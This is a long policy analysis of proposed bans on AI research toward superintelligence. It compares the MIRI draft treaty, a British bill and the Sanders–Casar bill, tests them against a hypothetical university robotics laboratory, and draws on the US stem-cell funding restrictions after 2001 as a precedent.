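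New training methods count as precursors under this definition, so a purely national ban should leave research on them alone. That would protect most AI scientists for now, but the protection has limits. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies damage national security by "publishing key techniques in research papers", so they would be unlikely to defend open publication for its own sake. A treaty that takes effect only once enough countries join could also leave researchers, like the doctoral student who fears a future ban, knowing for years which topics it would restrict but not when.

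### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Governments can look for large computing clusters because they use a lot of power and their chips come from a few suppliers. Research ideas are harder to find, so the draft relies largely on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They think governments could track a significant share of the researchers who matter. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and governments would monitor where these people work. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum.

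Inspectors would also examine training runs. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit all the code and give officials access to the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an official whitelist. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This is one of the draft's better ideas, because a secret group that found a better algorithm would risk discovery by using it on any large monitored cluster.

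The whitelist would also affect honest scientists. A university team might want to train a weather model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about three weeks' work for 16 H100 chips. The draft encourages applied research, and officials could approve such projects by default. But if the team invented a useful new training technique, it could not try the technique at that scale until officials had added it to the list. Scientists are used to methods being legal unless a rule forbids them.

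Researchers could ask the treaty's research division in advance whether a project was allowed, but the answer might not last. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundary of restricted research at once if they saw a security risk in waiting, and the change would stand for thirty days before the governing council had to approve it. A footnote also suggests that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. With penalties that severe possible, even a very small doubt about whether a project is legal could stop it.

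*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on particular AI research. Some are fairly routine, such as making laboratories keep records. Others include software that monitors researchers' computers, official review of papers before publication, sting operations and polygraphs. Scher admits that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

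Suppose officials test 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are secretly breaking the ban. The test catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so officials would suspect 16 guilty people and 999 innocent ones. Some of the 999 would no doubt clear their names quickly, but their colleagues might still decide to work on something else.

MIRI's researchers do not deny that lawful work would suffer. In the 2025 draft, they hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but expect the restriction to be somewhat broad within it. Scher's later paper warns that governments could implement the rules badly and damage research that the ban does not cover. It also gives an informal guess that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level. It gives no similar estimate for related lawful research.

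### Whether rivals would stop

The most common objection is that other countries would carry on. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Scher and colleagues agree with much of this. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to pressure everyone else, at first with export controls and sanctions. Barnett says that in extreme cases governments might have to use military force against a forbidden project. A ban that depends on such threats could start a war, and its supporters should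 take that risk into account.

The objection is therefore strong against a ban in one country and much weaker against a treaty that both powers want. It is unclear whether they will want one, and the draft concedes that neither government was worried enough in 2025. By September 2026 world leaders at the UN were calling for restraint in the superintelligence race, but such speeches do not commit anyone to let foreign inspectors into laboratories. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words but asked for "practical solutions".

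Even if the United States and China both joined the draft treaty, either could block inspectors from searching a suspected site on its own territory. The two countries would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which would have to approve such searches unanimously. The drafters expect each country's intelligence services to fill the gap. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but counting missiles is easier than finding researchers who are working on a new idea.

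Leahy and Alfour question whether a country would benefit from reaching superintelligence first. Bessent's argument depends on the leading country controlling what it builds. If nobody can control superintelligence, getting there first gains a country nothing, and it should stop even if its rival continues. This will not persuade a government that thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control. By ControlAI's own reasoning, a country that restricted the precursors on its own would also give up real economic and military advantages.

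### Whether research would move or go underground

Researchers who face prison at home might continue their work abroad. Leahy and Alfour make a similar objection to an American ban on new data centres, because companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. The objection applies at least as well to research, because scientists are easier to move than data centres. A country that acted alone in banning a research direction could lose the scientists and its ability to monitor their work.

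A nearly global treaty would leave researchers fewer places to go, and export controls would make it hard to get chips in those places. Some researchers could still move, and Barnett acknowledges that the planned interviews would fail if they went to states that refused to cooperate.

Researchers might find it easier to work in secret than to move. According to earlier work by Barnett that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a secret group could not easily run large experiments without a cluster that inspectors might notice.

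The ban would also deter most people without any inspection, because they want legal jobs. If effort fell to 10% of its current level, as Scher guesses, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the earlier calculation would become 42. Progress might slow less than that, because the few who carried on might be unusually able and AI systems could replace many of those who stopped.

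Automated AI research has become a much more serious problem for the proposal since MIRI published its draft. MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project still needs computers but no longer rare experts. Barnett expects that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

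Supporters see this as a reason to hurry. It could also mean that a ban will come too late to do much good. Human scientists would still obey the ban, so it would do its full harm to science, while automated research continued wherever someone had enough hidden chips.

### Whether governments would abuse the surveillance

A system that records where AI researchers work, what they are writing and whom they talk to would help a government that wanted to silence them. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance as major risks of the enforcement methods. For example, an official might call a scientist in for repeated interviews after they criticised the government's use of AI.

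The draft replies that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. It proposes reducing the danger of abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly and having several countries share control. Scher suggests that software could review code and pass only suspected violations to human inspectors.

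These safeguards might work fairly well in a country with independent courts. They offer less to a researcher in a country without such courts, such as China, which would have to be one of the treaty's two leaders. The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship also depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant and uncertain danger.

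Some of the methods are much less intrusive than others. Protecting whistleblowers does not require anyone to watch scientists who follow the rules, and Scher ranks it among the most effective ways to find secret projects. A government could start with whistleblower protection and postpone the monitoring software and lie detectors, perhaps indefinitely.

### Whether the case survives if the risk is 1%

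Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September that it was above 10% within the next decade. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that the world must act on the warning signs immediately, but the news site that published his essay paired it with one by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of such warnings. These are all personal judgements with no past cases to check them against.

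Scher and colleagues rest their case on a 10% risk. To see whether it works at 1%, let p be the chance of extinction without a ban, and r the share of that risk the ban removes. Let N be the number of people alive, c the number of people who die each year because the ban delays useful AI, and T its length in years. Counting only lives, the ban is worth having if

p × r × N > c × T, which is the same as p > (c × T) / (r × N).

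With 8 billion people and a 20-year ban, some hypothetical values of r and c give these results.

| Share of the risk removed | Deaths a year from delayed benefits | Ban is worth having if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 million | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1 million | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5 million | 12.5% |

A person who puts the risk at 10% should support the ban in every row but the last. At 1%, the ban is justified only in the first row. So the argument can hold at a much lower estimate of the danger, but only if the ban works well and does little harm. A ban that drove development into secret military programmes could increase the risk, and then no value of p would justify it.

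Counting future generations does not clearly favour the ban. It makes N vastly larger, so a 1% risk seems to justify almost anything, but a one-in-a-million risk might too, and few people would accept a ban over a risk that small. Future generations would also suffer if the surveillance helped to create a lasting dictatorship.

Scher and colleagues make another argument that appears to work even if the risk of extinction is 1%. They say governments already impose strict safeguards, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and involve far fewer potential deaths. By that standard, a 1% risk of extinction would easily justify strict safeguards. But nuclear safety rules mostly govern reactors and leave physicists free to study fission, so the comparison supports limiting large training runs better than it supports banning research.

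The treaty's compute limit and its research restrictions need separate justification. If the limit alone removes 40% of the risk, and adding the restrictions raises this to 50%, the restrictions account for only 10 percentage points. They should be judged on that gain and on the extra burden they impose. To justify them, someone who puts the risk at 1% would need good evidence that the compute limit will fail without them.

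The length of the ban matters too. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough. In the table's third row, a five-year ban that still removed a tenth of the danger would be worth having at a risk of about 0.6%.

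A cautious government could also begin with the compute limit and use the monitored training runs to measure algorithmic progress, which is one of the purposes the draft gives them. It would restrict research only if those runs showed models were still improving quickly. Scientists would keep their freedom for longer, and might never lose it. But another advance like the transformer could make the compute limit useless before the government had time to react.

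## How three draft bans would apply to a university robotics laboratory

A British bill, the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are now detailed enough to test whether a ban could stop superintelligence and little else. A university robotics laboratory is a good test case because it uses many of the same techniques as the companies trying to build superintelligence, without sharing that goal.

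Suppose the laboratory has three projects. One is a planner that uses an auction to divide search tasks among ten rescue robots. People wrote all its rules by hand, as they did for the two-robot auction described earlier, and it does not learn.

In the shared-model project, the robots learn together which ground they can cross. Each robot carries a copy of a small neural network and trains it on what its own camera sees. When two robots meet, they average their networks' weights, so the team needs no central server. If a weight is 3 on one robot, 6 on another and 12 on a third, repeated averaging in pairs brings all three close to 7.

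In the reward-writing project, a language model helps teach the robots to carry a stretcher. Robots that learn by trial and error need a reward function, which is code that scores their behaviour. The language model, which the laboratory downloaded, writes 16 reward functions. A simulator trains a robot team with each one, and the model uses the results to write 16 more. After five rounds it has written 80, and the laboratory keeps the best.

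### Where the drafts stand

None of the three draft bans is law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill in September 2026, but the campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, meaning one not proposed by the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

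ControlAI published its draft before Sobel introduced the bill, so Parliament's version may differ in places. The draft mistakenly attaches the fine for ignoring safety precautions to section 13(7), which sets out a duty of the home secretary, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. No government has adopted the proposed MIRI treaty.

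### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The shared model and the language model plainly qualify. The auction planner may not, since its programmers specified every rule, though not every plan the rules produce. The bill doesn't ban AI systems in general, so this uncertainty matters less than it might seem.

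The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to neutralise, evade or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Unusually, the definition doesn't compare the system with human intelligence. Read literally, it might include an adaptive swarm of armed drones that could defeat an army, even if the drones were no good at anything else. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would have to take this reading seriously. Rescue robots that search rubble don't come close to meeting the definition.

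The draft makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It specifies some of the work that counts as facilitating, and a robotics laboratory could break the law by doing such work.

Work counts if its purpose is to materially improve a "precursor skill", an ability that suggests an AI system is getting closer to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to include four such skills in regulations: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. High-risk technology includes "robotic systems or unmanned systems capable of causing physical harm".

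The auction planner is outside the ban. The ban's last phrase covers the ability to design, produce, modify or procure dangerous robots, not all work with robots that can hurt people, such as a 50-kilogram rescue robot that can break someone's foot. The planner only directs existing robots to locations. It doesn't acquire money either, because its bids are in minutes.

The answer would change if the laboratory asked its language model to redesign the robots' arms without human direction. The model would then be designing robotic systems that could injure people, and an experiment meant to make it better at this could count as improving a precursor skill. The definition also requires a "substantial risk to public safety", and the laboratory could reasonably argue that a stretcher-carrying arm poses none. But the wording lists robots capable of physical harm among its examples of technologies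 that pose such a risk.

### Automated AI research in the British bill

The draft affects the reward-writing project more directly, because it treats automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", meaning a scientific or technological goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Its list of examples includes enabling AI systems to "design, implement or modify feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms for AI systems". The laboratory's language model does this, and the robots it helps to train are AI systems under the wide definition. The example applies even though the robots carry stretchers and the experiment fits on one desktop computer.

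The project is probably lawful if a student approves the reward functions before each training round. The ban covers AI that acts with "material autonomy", which means that the AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

But the draft does not define a material stage. The student has to give five approvals if each round is a stage, or 80 if each reward function is. At ten minutes an approval, that takes either 50 minutes or more than 13 hours of the student's time. A laboratory that wanted to be sure of complying would accept the 13 hours or drop the project.

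A company could exploit the same exception. Under the draft's section on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the section on automated research has no such wording. A company running thousands of automated experiments a day could pay someone to approve each stage without reading it, then argue that its AI lacked material autonomy. A judge might reject that argument, but the wording doesn't rule it out. The clause could therefore stop a careful student without stopping a determined company, which is its real target.

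The shared-model project is harder to judge. The list of automated research also includes training AI systems and acquiring data to improve them, and the robots do both. If they follow fixed routes and use a training method that people chose beforehand, they don't influence the research, and the project should fall outside the ban. If the robots choose to visit the places where their network makes the most mistakes, they influence the training, and the laboratory would have to argue that learning on the job isn't, to a substantial extent, "AI research and development". Most roboticists would probably agree, but the list doesn't distinguish learning on the job from AI research and development.

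### Penalties and defences in the British bill

Individuals would face up to life imprisonment for developing superintelligence, facilitating its development or doing automated AI research. A court could fine an organisation £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a university with a turnover of £500 million, that is £50 million. The court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about £68,000 for this university, for as long as the offence continued. It would also have to confiscate relevant models, data, research records and equipment, and normally destroy them.

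A judge would have to consider the offender's seniority and precautions, so a student would be very unlikely to get a life sentence for a stretcher experiment. But a heavy maximum sentence can deter people even if judges never impose it.

The draft would not let the laboratory defend itself against the intentional offence by arguing that its work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind" or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". ControlAI has a reason to exclude these defences, since every AI company can point to a medical or scientific purpose, and a ban that accepted such purposes would stop few of them. But the same wording removes the most natural defence for a laboratory that really does study rescue.

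Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence is treated as having committed it too, which could include a professor whose student runs the experiment. An individual can escape liability by proving that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

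The words "or might" weaken this defence in doubtful cases. Suppose a student asks the university's lawyers about the reward-writing project, and they reply in writing that it might be unlawful. If the student goes ahead, they will find it hard to claim ignorance of that possibility. The defence helps people who could not have seen a problem, but offers little to someone who saw one and reasonably judged the work legal.

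Under the recklessness offence, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their work could help to develop superintelligence, and they failed to give that risk the consideration that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have given. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, meaning one that an expert would call a meaningful increase. Experts could easily disagree about that, and the laboratory would learn only at trial which of them the court believed.

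### Safeguards in the British bill

The draft contains protections for research. The home secretary would write regulations on the precautions that AI developers must take, such as filtering training data. Before making these rules, the home secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment explaining what danger each precaution addresses and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary would have to review this assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk of its work, so a small robotics group should face light requirements.

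This is a good procedure, and few laws on new technology require anything as thorough. But it applies only to the regulations on precautions. The offence of automated AI research has no proportionality test, so it applies to a small laboratory in the same way as to a large company.

The precautions could still surprise roboticists, because they also cover abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but could produce "transferable gains" in one. Suppose the laboratory trains its language model further to write better reward functions. The model may become better at programming in general, which may also make it better at hacking. The laboratory would then have to manage a cyberattack risk that it had never considered. This is reasonable to ask of a group that is improving a powerful model, but far less so of one that is adjusting a small model with little programming ability.

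The draft also requires a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting accidents. Someone who had taken the prescribed measures could use it to report an experiment that produced an unexpected ability. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the home secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. Some offences could therefore apply for up to three months before the scheme was available. The offences that depend on precursor skills would probably start later, since the minister would have to specify the skills first.

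Self-reporting deals with what has already happened, and the draft gives the laboratory no way to ask for a binding answer before it starts work. The minister could also add skills and accelerants by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so a doctoral topic that was permitted at the start might be banned before the student finishes.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The American bill changed in September. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, with no exemption for research. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. A model that only equals people at a third of all tasks could meet the early definition but not the later one.

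The narrower definition protects the laboratory less than it appears to, because the bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

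The auction planner does none of these things and is safely outside the ban. If a court treated the six traits only as examples, a prosecutor could claim that better coordination also "could lead to" superintelligence, perhaps by helping large teams of AI agents work together, but that charge would be far-fetched for a planner that coordinates ten robots.

The ban might cover the shared-model project because the robots change their own neural networks as they learn, which could count as modifying their own functions. If "functions" means what the robots do, getting better at judging muddy ground doesn't change their functions. If it means how they process information, the ban covers every robot that keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory. A sensible court would probably ask whether the change could lead to superintelligence, and would rule in the laboratory's favour. But the roboticists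 couldn't be certain of that, and they would face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

The reward-writing project is most at risk, mainly because it uses a language model. The bill bans possessing or deploying a system with a precursor trait, and its sponsors say today's models can already automate AI research. Almost any capable language model can also deceive people, if only by bluffing in a game. If such a model counts as having a precursor trait, the laboratory would break the law by keeping it on its computer, even if nobody ran the experiment. Using a company's model over the internet might avoid possession, but a prosecutor could still argue that the laboratory had deployed it.

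The British and American bills therefore have different flaws. Under the British bill, the laboratory could lawfully keep using its language model if a person approved each stage of the project. Under the American bill, it would need a weaker model even with that approval, because the offence depends on what the model can do.

The bill's temporary pause is much easier for a university to understand. According to Stan, it applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and ends once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The laboratory's own networks are far below that threshold. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause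 all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His description fits the pause, but the ban on precursor traits could reach much further.

### Article VIII of the MIRI treaty

The MIRI treaty is the only one of the three drafts that openly sets out to restrict research, and its Article VIII specifies which research. In some ways it is still the best of the three for a robotics laboratory, because the drafters considered people who build specialised systems. Scher and colleagues want to stop more capable general models while allowing narrow ones, and they promise explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. A carve-out for task-specific robotics fits the auction planner, which needs no training and is clearly outside the ban.

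The compute limits hardly affect the laboratory either. Suppose the shared network has a million weights and the robots train it on ten billion examples, a generous number. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per example, this takes 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The treaty requires approval only above 10^22 FLOP, about 170,000 times more. No inspector would need to see the code, although the laboratory might have to train the network in a monitored building if the university kept all its AI chips in one large cluster.

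Article VIII creates a serious problem for the shared-model project because it prohibits certain decentralised training methods. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that may stay unmonitored, can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. If someone found a way to train one model efficiently across 100 scattered clusters of this size, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same week with about $50 million worth of chips, and no cluster would exceed the 16-chip limit.

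Training a forbidden model on computers in separate buildings is difficult mainly because they exchange data much more slowly than chips in one room. The rescue robots have a worse version of this problem because they must share what they learn over a weak radio link. A method that let them do so with very few messages might also help someone train a forbidden model. The treaty may therefore have to suppress the method even though its use in rescue robots is exempt.

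Whether the ban covers the laboratory probably depends on how general its method is. If the laboratory uses an ordinary averaging technique and studies only how well the robots cross rubble, the carve-out should protect it. If it invents a technique that would work for large language models, the ban likely applies, even though the laboratory trained only a small model to map muddy ground. Many projects start as the first kind and become the second, since roboticists like to find that their methods work elsewhere.

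The reward-writing project is easier to defend under the treaty than under either bill. The treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, and the robots are a specialised use. The laboratory could probably continue as long as it wrote rewards only for robots. If it tested the same technique on a language model and found that it made the model more capable, it would be doing the research the treaty is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues worry especially about discoveries that get much more out of the computation used to adjust or run an existing model.

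Article VIII covers publishing and teaching as well as experiments. This would burden the shared-model group, whose members might be allowed to use a technique on their robots but not to describe it at a conference. A graduate course on decentralised training could raise the same problem, even if nobody in the class trained a model. The drafters point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But a nuclear physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns a weapon, whereas an averaging method looks the same for ten robots and for a thousand chips.

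The American bill is more lenient on teaching. It prohibits possessing, funding, developing or deploying a system, which doesn't obviously include explaining one to students. The British draft falls in between. It doesn't mention teaching, but a professor who published working code for automated reward design might count as pursuing the goal of automated AI research.

Under the treaty, unlike the bills, the laboratory could ask a research division whether the ban covers its work. The shared-model group would benefit most from asking, even though the answer might later change.

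| Project | British draft | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction planner | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Shared model without a server | Doubtful if the robots choose their own training data, otherwise probably outside | Doubtful, because the robots modify themselves | Doubtful, because the use is exempt but the method may not be |
| Language model that writes rewards | Inside, unless a person approves each stage | Inside, if today's language models have a banned trait | Probably outside while it concerns only robots |

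None of the three bans would catch the planner, which bodes well for much of multi-robot research, where people write coordination rules by hand. But the field is moving towards learned methods, and it is less clear whether the bans would cover those. A broader ban is also not always stricter on a particular project. The treaty would restrict far more AI research than the British bill is meant to, yet it is more lenient towards the reward-writing project because it distinguishes robots from general models.

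### Advance rulings and warnings

An office that answers questions before work starts would remove much of the doubt about the shared-model project. Its answer has to bind prosecutors to be useful, because otherwise a student who relied on it could still be prosecuted. It also has to last as long as the project, since a ruling that officials can withdraw next month doesn't help someone planning a four-year doctorate.

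A lasting ruling reduces safety because the office has to judge a project from a description, before anyone knows what the research will find. If the robots' averaging method turned out in the second year to work for large language models, a four-year ruling would protect dangerous research for another two years. The office could make the ruling lapse when a project changes direction, but the laboratory would then have to decide whether its project had changed enough.

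A refusal can also suggest which methods work on large models. If officials approve nine averaging methods and reject the tenth, everyone who hears about it will suspect that the tenth does. The office could keep its decisions secret, but then other laboratories couldn't learn from them and would have to send in their own questions.

A government could instead warn people before prosecuting them. The British draft already allows the minister to issue a suspension notice, which orders someone to stop a named activity and gives the reasons. If a first mistake in a doubtful area led only to such a notice, a student could start the reward-writing project without fearing prison. Under the draft, however, prosecutors could act without any notice. Making the warning compulsory would greatly reduce the chill, but some dangerous work would continue until officials found it. That risk might be acceptable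 for a student with a desktop computer, but it would be reckless to give a company with 100,000 chips the same leniency.

### Numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold is the simplest fix for vague wording. The American pause applies at 10^25 operations, so a laboratory can work out in a few minutes whether it is covered. If the bill's ban on precursor traits had the same threshold, it would not cover the shared-model project, whose network needs less than a hundred-millionth of that computation.

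The bill's threshold might not protect the reward-writing project. The project's robots are small, but the language model that helps train them could have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and the laboratory possesses it. To protect the project, the bill would have to apply the threshold to the system being improved or stop punishing possession by people who did not build the model.

The British draft uses numbers more cautiously. Regulations could set thresholds for a material improvement in a precursor skill, but these would count only as evidence. This prevents a company from tuning its model to score just below a published limit, but it also means that a laboratory could stay under every threshold and still lose in court. Binding thresholds would give laboratories more certainty but would be easy to game, so a government has to choose between certainty and resistance to gaming.

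Any threshold would also have to be lowered as training methods improved, so a laboratory could not assume that the current one would last through a student's doctorate.

### Intent requirements

The British draft punishes automated AI research only when it is intentional, so it appears to protect people who do it by accident. The intent requirement wouldn't protect the student in the reward-writing project, who intends to let the language model design rewards. A harmless reason wouldn't help the student, because the draft doesn't require any wish to build superintelligence.

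A stronger version would punish only people who aim to create superintelligence. All three of the laboratory's projects would be lawful, and so would nearly all university research. Several AI companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so the rule would still reach them at first, but they would presumably stop saying so. A prosecutor would then have to prove what executives privately wanted. The rule also wouldn't cover a company that built superintelligence by accident while trying to sell a better programming assistant.

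Both bills also cover recklessness, for fear that nobody will know a model is dangerous until it exists, and that an accident could be as deadly as a deliberate attempt. A compromise would keep the recklessness offence for organisations with enormous computing resources and require proof of intent for everyone else. A small group that made a sudden discovery would then escape punishment, but would still need somewhere to run it at scale.

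### Carve-outs

The treaty's exemption for task-specific AI is probably the most useful protection for roboticists. It depends on what a system is for, which a laboratory can usually explain, rather than on whether a technique might one day contribute to something else.

The exemption is weaker when the same technique works for both robotics and language models. A company could develop a general training method on warehouse robots, call the work robotics, and later use the method on a language model. The drafters could exempt the application but not any new method it produces, as Article VIII seems to do for decentralised training. That would close the loophole, but the laboratory would again be unsure whether its shared-model project is allowed.

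Drafters could also exempt universities. This exemption would be easy to understand, and most academic groups lack the computing power to build a frontier model. But companies already fund a great deal of academic AI research, and a company could pay a university to do the research it is forbidden to do itself. Limiting the exemption to universities with modest computing resources would reduce this risk but not remove it, because many important training ideas need little computing power to develop.

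The British draft's carve-out for freedom of expression is much narrower. It applies only to the AI's skill at manipulating people, and exempts cases where the people it persuades merely express opinions or do other things that human rights law protects. This could help someone who studies political persuasion, but it is irrelevant to robots. Courts would have to decide whether free-speech law protects the research itself.

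One clause could combine several of these devices, for example by banning automated AI research only if the system being improved is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^22 FLOP. The laboratory's three projects would all be lawful, and no lawyer would need to define "material stage". But a company could let AI agents refine new training methods on thousands of small models, without any human approval, and break the law only when it used the best method in a large run. Supporters of a ban would want inspectors to catch the company then, because otherwise it would have done most of the dangerous work legally in the small experiments.

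### Expiry dates

A student who knows that a ban will last three years can study something else and return when it ends. A fixed end date also means that Parliament or Congress has to look at the evidence again before renewing the ban. The British draft sets no expiry date for the ban itself, but it does for emergency directions, which let the minister stop an activity even if nobody has broken the law. These last for no more than six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons before renewing one.

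The American pause ends when a particular event occurs, instead of on a set date. A future Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the new department's staff, while one that disliked regulation could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules. A researcher can't tell which will happen. The MIRI treaty has no fixed end date either.

An expiry date is attractive because it is known in advance, but this also makes it risky. A company that knows when a ban will end can buy chips, hire staff and prepare its largest training run for the day after. If the legislature is divided or distracted when the date arrives, the ban lapses whether or not anyone has made superintelligence safe. A government could give the ban on superintelligence itself no end date and put one only on the doubtful additions, such as self-modifying systems or decentralised training methods.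 The shared-model group would then know when its position would next be reviewed, though companies could also plan around that date.

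## What happened when biology research was restricted

No country seems to have enforced a ban on an AI research direction, so the best evidence about such bans comes from biology. Since the 1970s, governments and scientists have stopped or hindered particular kinds of biology experiments several times. In a few cases, researchers later measured what happened to the field.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

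In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money only for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Researchers could still use private or state money to create and study new lines.

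Formally, this loosened the rules, because no federal grant had paid for such work before. But biologists had expected more. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had invited applications in 2000, and the new administration froze them. Most of the approved lines also turned out to contain mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to therapies.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used the decision as a natural experiment, a sudden outside change that affects one group but not a similar one. They counted how often later papers from the United States and from other countries cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 and was about as exciting, but no new rule affected it. If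 the US share of follow-up work fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

US stem-cell output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002–2003. The gap averaged 29% over 2004–2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the top 25 US universities lost about a third of their expected output on average, but had almost caught up by the end. Those at other US institutions lost 46% and never fully recovered. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could have done. Foreign partners helped too. The number of papers written only by Americans fell sharply, while the number with American and foreign authors fell only in 2001.

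These percentages exaggerate the loss to science as a whole, because the method compares the United States with other countries. If each side would have published 100 papers, but 20 of the American ones moved abroad, the count would be 80 against 120. That would look like a 33% American shortfall, even though the total would still be 200.

Much of the drop in 2001 came before the policy. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so work on many of the missing papers would have had to start before August. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. This is some of the best evidence that scientists react to a restriction before it exists, but it has weaknesses. Fear was not the only cause, because grant applications really were frozen. Work on some of the missing papers would have started even before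 the election, and the field had only three years of history from which to judge the trend.

The study can't separate work on new cell lines, which the policy targeted, from work on the approved lines, because both kinds of paper cite the same sources. But some of the burden clearly fell on legal research. A laboratory that used private money for new lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field", and complained about the time it took. Gage was reacting to the burden more than to legal danger, so this is not strictly a chilling effect.

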